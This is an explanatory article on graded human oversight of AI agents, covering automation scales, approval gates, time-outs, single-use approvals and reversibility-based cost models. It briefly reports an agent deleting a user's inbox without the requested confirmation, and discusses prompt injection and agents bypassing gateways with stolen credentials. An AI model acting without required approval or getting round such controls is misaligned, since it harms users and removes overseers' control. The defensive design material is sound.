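# Graded Human Oversight of AI Agents and Trust Earned Through Track Record

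## What does it mean to grade human oversight of an AI agent?

Under graded human oversight, a person's role in supervising an AI agent depends on what the agent is about to do. An agent in an accounts department might read invoices without asking anyone, need a person's approval to pay one, and be unable to change a supplier's bank details. In some versions, the agent also gets more freedom in a particular kind of work after doing it well for long enough.

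An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, usually over many steps. An action is one thing the agent does to the world outside it, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment. A chatbot can recommend a flight but leaves the traveller to book it, while an agent built on the same language model can book and pay for the flight on the airline's site. This difference matters for oversight because people can ignore bad advice, but they may not learn of a bad payment until the money has left the account.

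### In, on and out of the loop

An agent works in a cycle that engineers call the loop. It takes in the current state of its task, picks a step, carries it out and checks the result. Three common phrases describe a person's role in the loop. A human is "in the loop" if the cycle stops and waits for that person's decision, and "on the loop" if it runs by itself while the person watches and can step in. If it runs with nobody in a position to step in, the human is "out of the loop", and people tend to call the agent fully autonomous.

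"In the loop" can describe very different amounts of oversight. It applies to someone who approves every command and, on a generous reading, to someone who approves one payment a week while the agent does ten thousand other things. "Out of the loop" also has an older meaning. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses it for an operator who loses touch with minute-to-minute operations because tending the automation takes too much attention. A person assigned to be on the loop can be out of it in that sense within hours.

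Many levels of oversight lie between a person deciding everything and a machine running alone. Engineers began to define these levels long before language models existed.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people at the surface could control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off underwater jobs by itself. The realistic option was a machine with a computer that handled short stretches of work under a person's supervision. According to a later textbook, O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

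The scale has ten levels. The FAA chapter gives them in a later wording, which runs as follows in paraphrase, from least to most automated:

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes the suggestion or leaves it |
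| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Says yes or no |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Can stop the action before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the system judges it necessary | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Acts alone | Nothing |

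This table already includes most of the forms of oversight that designers now build into AI agents. At levels 2 to 4 a person chooses the action, at level 5 the person approves it, at level 6 the person can veto it, and at level 7 the system reports it afterward. These levels closely resemble the choose, confirm and notify gates of today's agents. A gate is a rule that sets what a person must do or be told when the agent is about to take a given kind of action.

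The steps differ in size. If the person doesn't respond, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the person's power over the action stays the same, but they become less likely to find out about it.

Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to use, but according to the textbook, the 1978 report never set out to do so. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It split the work of an automated system into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. A research agent could then be near the top of the scale for gathering and analysing information, because it reads hundreds of documents unsupervised,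 and near the bottom for carrying out actions, because a person sends every e-mail. The paper also argued that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Checking an agent's code is a different job from writing code, and a person may be good at only one of them.

Shneiderman (2020) objects to using a single scale that runs from human control to computer autonomy, because it implies that more of one must mean less of the other. Shneiderman puts the two on separate axes and asks designers to aim for both high automation and high human control. For example, an agent could make a hundred edits by itself, then list each one with an undo button beside it. This is a fair criticism of any scheme that gives a whole product one number, but it applies less to grading a single payment, where the agent either waits for an answer or goes ahead.

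### Five roles for the user

Later writers on agents built on language models most often start from the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades what the user does. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It describes five user roles, from the least autonomous agent to the most, and illustrates them all with the same model, tools, computer and request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

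As an **operator**, the user runs the project. The user decides to read reports first and look at datasets later, while the agent offers search queries, summaries and code completions. The agent can suggest an action but takes it only after the user agrees.

As a **collaborator**, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, perhaps leaving the reading to the agent and doing the data analysis themselves. The user can see all of the agent's work and take over any part of it.

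A user acting as a **consultant** has less control. The agent now leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which literature to explore further. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may not be able to take over the work or freely edit the output.

An **approver** hears from the agent only when the agent can't proceed alone: it lacks a password, a failure has halted the work, or a consequential action needs approval. The user can list in advance the actions that require approval. In the example, the agent picks a format for the final report and asks the user to approve it. It would have asked a consultant the more open question of what the report should be like.

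The **observer** can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The agent plans, works around obstacles and delivers the finished report.

The operator approves suggested actions, and so does the approver three levels up the scale. But the operator has directed the work all along and knows why an action is being suggested, while the approver may be seeing the matter for the first time. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep the approver's role from turning into rubber-stamping. They also suggest that requiring approval may change little. In their example, an agent that can earn money by itself and one that can do so after a simple approval carry similar risks.

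Their scale also covers slightly more than human oversight. They define a "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which in a system of several agents is often another AI. An agent with an attentive approver may therefore have no human supervisor.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, lists this scale alongside others that grade autonomy by the tasks an agent performs and by the role the agent takes towards its user. The scale based on the user's role is the most convenient for deciding who must approve what, because it directly describes what a designer has to settle.

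### What an agent can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Their five versions of a research agent all use the same model and tools, from the one the user directs as an operator to the one that runs on its own while the user observes. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Conversely, they imagine a highly autonomous agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised all day in the background of an application.

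An agent's autonomy is only partly separate from its capability. A developer can always restrict a capable agent, but giving a weak agent more autonomy on a hard task doesn't make it more competent, and a person will soon have to step back in. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If the agent passes a chosen threshold, it counts as level 5, where the user is an observer. If it fails, the evaluator adds more help in each round until it passes. The test therefore measures how much help the agent needs, which depends at least partly on its capability.

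Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, draw the line more firmly. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil, and their comparison is with employees: a person may be perfectly able to do a job alone and still need a signature first. They give every system two grades. The capability level, C1 to C5, records what it can do, from recognising patterns to running an entire operation. The allowed level, A1 to A5, records what the company lets it do:

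- At A1 the agent performs a small task when a person calls it.
- At A2 it advises, and people carry out whatever they decide.
- At A3 it acts under supervision. Each action needs human approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some other means of limiting the damage.
- At A4 people set the goals and limits and no longer approve individual steps.
- At A5 people write the policies and the agent makes the decisions.

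Assessors first determine a system's capability level, which limits the A level it can have. A C3 system, for example, can have A3 at most. They then ask whether the risk at a given A level is acceptable, considering how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would be accountable for it. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to fall between A1 and A3.

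Two systems in use at the company show the gap between the grades. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole repair, which makes it C4, but the company runs it at A3 because a careless repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3, but the company holds it at A2, advice only, because its conclusions are hard to check against outside records and nobody can undo the choice of wrongly sized equipment once it is down the well. These cases show that a firm can run an agent below its ability and give reasons for doing so, but not whether this prevented any accidents. Zheng and colleagues leave the evaluation of their framework to future work.

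*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) draws a finer distinction by separating permission to take part in an action from how independently the agent may proceed. For instance, an agent could have permission to work on refunds, but only to draft a proposal. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five user roles for regulated industries, adds that designers can decide whether a person must approve an action, but changing the approval rule doesn't change whether the action can be undone. That depends on the action itself and the tools behind it.

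### One grade for the agent, or one for each kind of action

The accounts agent reads invoices freely, files them and reports what it filed, asks before paying, and cannot touch bank details. No single grade for the whole agent would fit. A grade based on its freest work would make it look almost autonomous, one based on its most restricted work would make it look tightly controlled, and an average of the two would not describe any of its work.

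Levels are also numbered differently from scale to scale, so a manager who hears only that an agent is "level 2" learns very little. Approval before an action is level 5 of 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues'. It is "A2" in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, but at ExxonMobil "A2" means that the agent only gives advice.

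The alternative is to grade each kind of action. Under the FAA's 2003 design rules, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred course (level 4 in the table above) for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, sets a maximum level for each class of action in each phase of a program's life. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has designers set autonomy for each class of task at the point where expected harm balances the cost of human review.

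Existing software can do this. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the harness, the software around a model that runs its tools and enforces its limits. It describes autonomy as a harness setting that operators can adjust by task, tool and organisational policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has permission modes that range from running fully autonomously to requiring approval for every tool call. Project settings can name the commands that need approval, and an organisation can impose limits that no project can override. The same agent can therefore edit files freely in one project and need approval in another, with no change to the model.

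Grading by action requires someone to sort the actions, and Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. Whole-agent grades are easier for the lawyers and risk managers who sit on review panels, which is one reason Zheng and colleagues limited their scale to five grades.

A harder problem is that actions combine. In ExxonMobil's data-repair system, each component agent rates only C3, but together they find a gap, work out its cause and launch the repair, and the whole system rates C4. A reviewer who checked the steps one at a time could approve them all without noticing their combined effect. This is a good reason to limit the agent as a whole, for example with the maximum level that Feng and colleagues would write into an "autonomy certificate", and to set rules for each kind of action within that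 limit.

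## How do block, choose, confirm and notify gates work?

The accounts agent already meets three of the four gates: a block on bank details, a confirm gate on payments and a notify gate on filing. The fourth, choose, suits cases with more than one sensible answer. If a supplier has sent two versions of an invoice, the agent can show them side by side and wait for someone to choose which one to pay.

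| Gate | What the agent prepares | What the person sees | What the software holds | What the log should show | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | At most a draft, or a note of what needs doing | A job to do themselves | The action, for good | Any attempt the agent made | The action doesn't happen |
| Choose | Two or more options | A list to pick from | Every option | The options and the pick | The action doesn't happen |
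| Confirm | One complete action | The action, with a yes and a no | The action | The action, the answer, who gave it and when | The action doesn't happen |
| Notify | The action and a report of it | The report, ideally with an undo button | Nothing | The action, the notice and any undo | The action stands |

The last column matters most. A hard gate uses software outside the model to hold an action until a person responds. Block, choose and confirm can all be hard gates, because the action doesn't happen if nobody responds. Notify can't be one, because it sends a soft notification, which tells a person something without holding up the action.

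### Other names for the gates

Block, choose, confirm and notify are convenient labels rather than a standard, and authors divide the scale in different places. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of the guidance for agent builders from Amazon's cloud business, sorts actions into three tiers. In the autonomous tier, the agent acts alone because the risk is low and someone could undo the result. In the notify tier, for medium risks, the agent goes ahead and an operator hears about it. In the approve tier, for actions that carry a high risk or can't be undone, the agent needs an explicit yes. The notify and approve tiers match the notify and confirm gates, while the autonomous tier has no gate. No tier covers choosing between options or forbidden actions, though AWS can forbid actions through separate access policies.

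*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) comes closer to the set of four. It covers agents that manage Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their servers, and grades the agents' actions as auto, notify, approval or denied. *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for agents, has permit, defer and deny, but not notify. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) lists five modes, two of which let a person interrupt the machine or take it over at any time. Gates don't allow this because they apply just before or just after an action.

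"Autonomous" can also mean different things. In *Designing For Agentic AI*, Yocco describes an "Act Autonomously" setting under which the agent still tells the user what it did. That is a notify gate, whereas AWS's autonomous tier doesn't guarantee a notification.

### A confirm gate, step by step

A gate acts on a language model's request to use a tool. The model can pay an invoice, for example, only by writing a request for the harness, the program around it, to run a payment tool with arguments such as the supplier, the amount and the account.

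The harness first finds the rule that applies. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) puts rules that forbid an action first, then rules that allow it, and then a person's decision on whatever is left. This order is sensible because if the harness checked the allowing rules first, a broad permission to use the payment tool could let through a payment that a narrower rule forbids.

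If an action needs approval, the software pauses it. In the design described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software saves a snapshot of the whole request, sends it to the approver and suspends that task while the agent is free to work on others. If the approver agrees, the software restores the snapshot and continues from the same point, so the parameters can't change during the wait. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason.

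AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a hold in which the workflow issues a token that identifies the paused step, then stops. The reviewer decides in an approval app, which sends the token back with a success or a failure. The app holds the credentials for sending it back, so an agent without them can't approve its own request.

The approver needs enough information to judge the action. AWS recommends showing the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history so far. Podala Narasimha adds the name of whoever asked for the work, the exact arguments and a preview of what would change. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the screen also uses colour to show how hard the action is to undo, and a note shows what will happen if the user doesn't respond.

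Many products give the user little information when they ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. Most of these requests show a raw command on a single line. ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the agent Manus ask whether to allow the action without giving any context.

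The description a person reads before approving a request may also be misleading. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, draws design rules from building one harness and testing ten others, and points out that the model writes the description of its own request, so a dangerous command can arrive with a reassuring explanation. Joshi wants the harness's own warning to appear first, in a separate row, and would let someone refuse a request from a locked phone but not approve one.

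Finally, the software logs the decision. AWS's list covers the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, and the times of the notice and the answer. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* keeps a similar table, but its decision column accepts only "approved" or "rejected", so it can't show that a request expired. An auditor would want that recorded to distinguish a refusal from a failure to respond.

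### Choose, block and notify

A choose gate gives the agent more to prepare, because it must be able to carry out every option it offers. The software holds all the options until the person picks one. Designers could build this with "return of control", a feature of one AWS agent service that passes the proposed call to the surrounding application, which can show it to the user, change its parameters or reject it. Some confirm gates give the person some choice by adding a button for editing the action. With either kind of gate, the person mostly sees what the agent found, so a traveller won't see the cheapest flight if the agent missed it.

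To block an action, the software can refuse the request immediately or hide the tool from the agent. The list of tools that AWS's gateway gives the agent omits any that its policies would always refuse. A refusal can also direct the agent to a permitted alternative. In Podala Narasimha's design, an agent that tries to delete a running program gets a message telling it to open a pull request instead, which is a proposed change that a person reviews. The software should also log refused attempts, because a sudden run of them may mean that an attacker has taken control of the agent.

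At a notify gate, the agent acts before the person is notified, so protection depends on what the software records. Before the action runs, the software needs to save whatever an undo would require, such as the earlier version of a file. The software should also send the notice itself, because the person may never learn of an action that the model fails to report.

### When nobody answers

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lists the possible outcomes of an approval request. The operation runs only if the request is approved. A denial ends it, and a time-out either ends it or keeps it on hold.

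Designers disagree about whether approval requests should time out. AWS treats an approval process without a time-out as a mistake, because an absent reviewer can stall the agent indefinitely. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the operation. Cloudflare's examples include a reminder after 4 hours, escalation to a manager after 24 hours and expiry after 7 days. Joshi's rule is that software should never answer for the person, even with a no. Of the five harnesses where Joshi could see how unanswered requests are handled, four wait indefinitely.

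The choice makes little difference to the payment itself, since no money moves either way, but it does affect what the agent does next. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complains that requests to switch the agent into planning mode expire after 15 seconds. If the user is in another window at the time, Cursor tells the agent that the user rejected the switch. A refusal is usually the cautious answer, but here the agent was asking to plan before acting, so the refusal removed a safeguard. When a request expires, the system should at least tell the agent that nobody answered.

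When a scheduled job runs at 3 a.m., nobody is available to approve its actions. Joshi would have the job immediately refuse any action that needs approval, so its owner has to write rules in advance for whatever it must do without approval.

Some products treat silence as approval. Jules, Google's coding agent, shows its plan with a button to approve it. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, if the user navigates away, Jules will "eventually auto-approve the plan" on a timer. Little may be at stake, because Jules works on a copy of the code in a virtual machine. But the same timer on a payment would remove the protection that the button seems to offer. A request that is approved automatically when time runs out is not a gate, because the action goes ahead even if the person never saw the request.

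### Between confirm and notify

The Jules timer is a veto period, level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Its protection depends on how often a person looks before it runs out. Suppose a manager sees 60% of notices within an hour and objects to 80% of the bad actions they see. A one-hour veto period then stops 48% of bad actions (0.6 × 0.8). A confirm gate with the same manager stops at least 80%, because actions the manager hasn't seen stay on hold.

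Under notice with undo, the agent acts at once and the person can reverse the action afterwards. Yocco suggests a log of everything the agent has done, with an undo button beside each entry and any limit clearly stated, such as "Undo available for 15 minutes". An undo button helps with a moved file but not with an e-mail that someone has already read. For e-mail, a short veto period before sending works better. The "undo send" button in some mail programs works this way, since the program waits a few seconds before it sends the message.

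A periodic digest gathers many actions into one report, perhaps every evening. It interrupts people less, but an error made in the morning can spread all day before anyone sees it. If actions are only logged, nobody gets a message, so people have to check the log themselves. Both methods can reveal that an agent keeps making the same mistake, but people are unlikely to find out in time to stop a particular action.

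### Why the software has to do the holding

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her e-mail and told it to "confirm before acting". *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the agent began quickly deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Yue had first tried the agent on a small test list, but her real inbox was far larger. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she said the agent lost the instruction during compaction, when the software replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary to save space.

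Yue had asked for a confirm gate, but it existed only as a sentence in the model's instructions. A model reads such a sentence along with the rest of its input. A summary can drop it, the model can misread it, and an attacker can contradict it with text hidden in a web page or e-mail (prompt injection). Many products still depend on such rules. Wang and colleagues note that the rule files users write for Claude Code and Cursor rely on the model's compliance, which they call "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

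The alternative is to enforce the rule at a point every action must pass through. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises builders to treat the model as untrusted and to place a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway refuses every call that the policies attached to it don't allow. In one example, the policies permit refunds under $500 and forbid any refund more than 90 days after the order. Even if a customer talked the model into a $900 refund, the gateway would refuse it, because it checks the amount and not the conversation. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with file-deleting agents, where defences written into prompts worked for some models and not others.

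An enforced rule applies exactly as written, even if it was written incorrectly. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its rule allows only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. This kind of mistake is easier to find and fix than a model's occasional failure to follow instructions, since anyone can read the rule and test it.

A gateway also controls only what passes through it. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker has complete control of the agent, and so repeats the most important rules at the Kubernetes server in case the agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen password or token. The paper reports no measurements of how many attacks this would stop. Joshi's tests show how easily a harness can fall short, since Joshi's own breaks the design rule that refusals come before any other check. Even a rule with no gaps doesn't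 ensure that a permitted action is wise; for example, a $40 refund to the wrong customer passes every check on the amount.

### One approval for one action

Suppose a manager approves a refund of $120 and the agent then sends the payment system a request for $1,200. Permission to use the refund tool would cover both amounts. *ZeroGate* (2026) deals with this by issuing a pass that allows one exact action, once, for a short time. The pass records the action in a fixed format, whose authority it carries, and how long it lasts. Just before the request leaves, trusted software rebuilds the action from what it is about to send. The gate checks that the rebuilt action matches the one on the pass and that the pass is still valid, records the pass as used, and only then lets the request go.

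Podala Narasimha makes the comparison with a hash, a short code computed from the tool and its arguments. Changing the amount from $120 to $1,200 changes the code, so the approval no longer matches. The approval also expires. Otherwise, an agent could use an approval from March in June, after the customer has already been refunded another way.

*Agenra* (2026) adds that a permit counts as used even if the tool fails. For example, a payment service can take the money and then crash before it reports success, so an agent that tried again on the old approval might pay twice.

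Circumstances can change while a request awaits approval, even if the request doesn't. In *Faramesh*, the system records a person's approval, then evaluates the action again under the current rules and facts before running it. If the company has frozen the supplier's account since the request went out, the system blocks the payment despite the approval.

None of this covers what an action refers to. The text of a command to run a script stays the same after someone edits the script. Joshi lists a version of this problem as unsolved, in which a hash can protect a configuration file but not the programs named in it.

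Many products let users bypass all of these checks. Wang and colleagues found that the most common set of options in production is yes, no, and some way of remembering the answer, such as "always allow". Choosing "always allow" turns a confirm gate into a standing permission. AWS would limit such a permission to a specific command, kind of parameter or resource, and advises against permissions that cover every future operation of a given type. The agent also mustn't be able to edit the list of permissions, so Joshi would store it in a file that the model can't write to.

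### A cancelled flight

In Yocco's main example, an airline cancels a traveller's flight and a travel assistant has to deal with it. With a few additions, the example involves all four gates.

The assistant first searches for other flights. If it finds three that fit, it can show them to the traveller and ask which looks best. This is a choose gate, and the assistant books nothing until the traveller picks one.

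If one flight is clearly the best, the assistant can go straight to a confirm gate. Yocco's version is a preview of the whole plan: cancel flight UA456 and process the refund, book a seat on DL789 at 2:30, tell the hotel about the late arrival, and e-mail the new itinerary to the traveller and an assistant, Jane Doe. Below the plan are three buttons:

- "Proceed with this Plan" gives one yes to four actions. The software should tie it to those exact actions, including the price. Yocco's preview doesn't mention a fare, so the traveller would be agreeing to a purchase without knowing what it costs.
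- "Edit Plan" sends the plan back. The edited plan is a new proposal and needs a new yes.
- "Handle it Myself" hands the job to the traveller. The software should withdraw the request, so that a late tap on another device can't set the old plan going.

The software should check the seat and the fare again after the traveller says yes and before the refund. If the refund goes through first and DL789 has filled up in the meantime, the traveller has no seat on any flight. If the traveller is on a train with no signal, a time-out of several days is useless, because the flight leaves at 2:30. The request could go to Jane Doe after ten minutes, if the traveller has authorised her to answer. If she doesn't answer either, the assistant books nothing and the traveller may miss the last good flight, which is a real drawback of using a hard gate here.

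Now suppose the airline requires a passport number, but the traveller's employer has barred the assistant from entering identity documents. Under this block, the assistant can say which field is empty and link to the page, but it has no tool for filling in the field, so the traveller has to type the number.

A notify gate would suit the message to the hotel, which the traveller can correct with a phone call. Yocco also uses one for the flight, if the traveller has approved same-day, non-stop rebooking in advance. The assistant books the seat, then reports the new flight and the reason for it, with a button marked "Undo this Action". But the airline has already cancelled the original flight, so at best the button cancels the new booking and leaves the traveller without a flight.

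## Which actions should wait for a person, and which need only a notice?

Whether an agent should ask first depends on how fully someone can undo the action, how much harm an error could do, who would bear that harm, and whether anyone would notice in time. If the "Undo this Action" button on a rebooked flight can't restore the original seat, for example, a notice protects the traveller less than it seems to.

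### What makes an action risky

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". If the accounts agent files an invoice in the wrong folder, someone can move it back in a minute, but if it pays a fraudster, the money may be lost permanently. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, traces past incidents to tools that let agents do irreversible things, such as sending e-mails, running code and changing databases.

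Whether an action can be reversed doesn't determine how much harm it does. Nobody can unsend a thank-you note, but a badly worded one does little damage. A shop can put its website back online after an agent takes it down, but it won't recover the sales it lost while the site was down.

The ability to undo an action also helps only if someone uses it in time. A duplicate payment may go unnoticed until someone reconciles the accounts at the end of the month, by which time the supplier may have already spent the money.

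*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also considers whether an independent check such as software tests exists, whether an attacker could influence what the agent reads, and whether there is time for a competent review. If there isn't time, a person can approve a class of reversible actions in advance, within limits. Security software could then block a suspicious internet address by itself, as long as the block expires automatically.

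### How designers sort actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* classifies actions by reversibility and impact. Under its scheme, "deny" rules apply first, then "allow" rules, and a person decides on any action that neither covers. This default is cautious, but every gap in the "allow" rules produces another approval request.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a screen, lists particular actions instead:

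- The user has to take over for the last step of changing a password, or to get past a browser's security warning.
- The agent asks immediately before deleting data, confirming a financial transaction, installing new software or sending a message on the user's behalf.
- The user's original instruction can be enough for logging in to a site the user named, or for uploading or renaming files.

A list like this is easy to apply, but it requires the same oversight for deleting a temporary file as for deleting the only copy of a contract.

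*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades actions by what recovery would take. The gates below are the paper's suggested defaults, and the examples follow its definitions.

| Class | Example | Default gate |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Reading a file | None |
| R1, restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Notify |
| R2, compensable at a known cost | Creating a database table that someone can delete | Confirm, or act within an approved budget |
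| R3, hard to recover | Changing who has access to a system | Confirm each time |
| R4, irreversible | Sending information to an outsider | Never without explicit authorisation |

Their software puts any action it doesn't recognise in R4.

Other schemes divide actions differently. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve classes of action. It rates drafting a memo as fully reversible, blocking a card as partially reversible and notifying a customer as hard to reverse. It has a separate label, "amplifying", for creating another agent, because the new agent can take further actions. *POLAR* (2026) scores each tool call from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full weight, one that can only be compensated for loses part of it, and one with an external side effect scores 0.

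All these schemes depend on someone classifying the actions correctly. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI help. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 kept their draft class, 67 moved to a stricter one and 6 to a lighter one. The review shows how much a tool's class depends on what the reviewer counts as an effect. For example, a reviewer who counts the automatic notification triggered by a change will rate the change more strictly than one who doesn't. Because the review wasn't independent, it can't establish which ratings were right.

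### The same action in different environments

Software teams often keep several copies of a system. Engineers try out changes in development, rehearse them in staging and run the live service in production. Podala Narasimha varies the gate by copy:

| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews it before it takes effect |
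| Change something directly | Automatic | Notify | Confirm |
| Delete something | Confirm | Confirm | Block |

The same command could restart a test server that nobody is using or a shop's checkout page, where an error could lose the shop sales. Setting looser rules for development than for production works only if the two systems are separate. If an agent finds a production password in the development system, it could damage production while subject only to the development rules.

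The actions in the row for reading are also less safe than they look, because opening a web page can send private data, carried in the address, to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that requires approval before an agent that has read data contacts any destination outside an approved list. They applied it to recorded test runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. Their rule would have required approval for that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a rule that covers only actions that change something. It would have added nine requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The whole advantage came from treating web visits as possible leaks, and nobody tested whether a person would have refused the requests.

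### A simple cost model

A short calculation can show when asking first is worth the trouble. This one is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if it is wrong and nobody fixes it.
- *d* is the chance that a reviewer catches the error beforehand.
- *u* is the share of the loss that people avoid by noticing the error and undoing it afterwards.
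- *c* is the cost of a confirmation, including the reviewer's time and the delay.
- *n* is the cost of a notice.

A confirm gate costs *c* + *pL*(1 − *d*) per action on average, because the company pays for the review and for the errors that get past it. A notify gate costs *n* + *pL*(1 − *u*). Confirming is therefore worth it when

*pL*(*d* − *u*) > *c* − *n*.

Suppose the accounts agent gets 1% of its payments wrong and each error costs $500, so without review the average loss is $5 per payment. A reviewer catches half the errors. A confirmation costs $1 and a notice costs $0.10, so confirming costs $0.90 more.

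If people can recover 40% of the loss afterwards (*u* = 0.4), confirming avoids only $0.50 more in losses than a notice, so the notice is better. If they can recover nothing (*u* = 0), confirming avoids $2.50 more and is clearly worth it.

With *u* = 0 and the other numbers unchanged, confirming is cheaper than a notice when an error would cost more than $180. Spending limits use this logic. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. The choice also depends on the agent's reliability. For a $500 error, a notice becomes cheaper once the agent is wrong less than 0.36% of the time.

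The formula leaves out something important, however. It assumes that nobody can undo an error once a reviewer has approved it. If people recover the same 40% after a mistaken approval, the confirm gate costs *c* + *pL*(1 − *d*)(1 − *u*), and confirming is worth it when *pLd*(1 − *u*) > *c* − *n*. This reverses the answer for *u* = 0.4:

| Assumption | Average cost with confirm | Average cost with notify | Cheaper gate |
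|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 0.4, with no undo after approval | $3.50 | $3.10 | Notify |
| *u* = 0 | $3.50 | $5.10 | Confirm |
| *u* = 0.4, with the same undo after approval | $2.50 | $3.10 | Confirm |

The true figure is probably between those in the first and last rows, because people may not look again at a payment they have approved. In this example, confirming is cheaper if people recover more than 16% of the loss from wrongly approved payments. A designer should therefore send a report after approved actions too, and keep the undo available.

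The model also treats *d* as fixed, although reviewers may check less carefully as requests pile up. It also uses averages, which are hard to estimate for rare disasters. If an agent has never deleted a customer database, its owner has little basis for estimating how likely it is to do so. When there is time for an informed review, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* avoids this estimate by requiring approval if the possible harm is high or the action is hard to undo, however rarely the agent makes mistakes.

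### Actions that only look reversible

A designer can easily overestimate *u*. Deleting a message removes it from the screen, but the people who have read it still know what it said. If the designer enters 0.4 for a message that is irreversible, the formula selects a notice, and each action costs $5.10 on average instead of $3.50.

Waghmare and Sufi say an action can be undone exactly only if there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever undoes it has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A saved copy meets only the first of these requirements.

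Their experiments show that even a successful undo can destroy someone else's work. In one, an agent edited a file and a person then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the person's edit in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes kept the person's edit, and when both edits were on the same line, it left the conflict for a person to resolve. Similarly, deleting a new database table restored the database to its original state but destroyed a row that someone had added in the meantime.

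Whether an undo works can also depend on details the agent's designer doesn't control. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. Chromium (the browser that Chrome is built on) and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost unsaved text in an editor with formatting. The tests covered only a few browser versions and page designs, but they show that no single class for a "close tab" tool is right everywhere.

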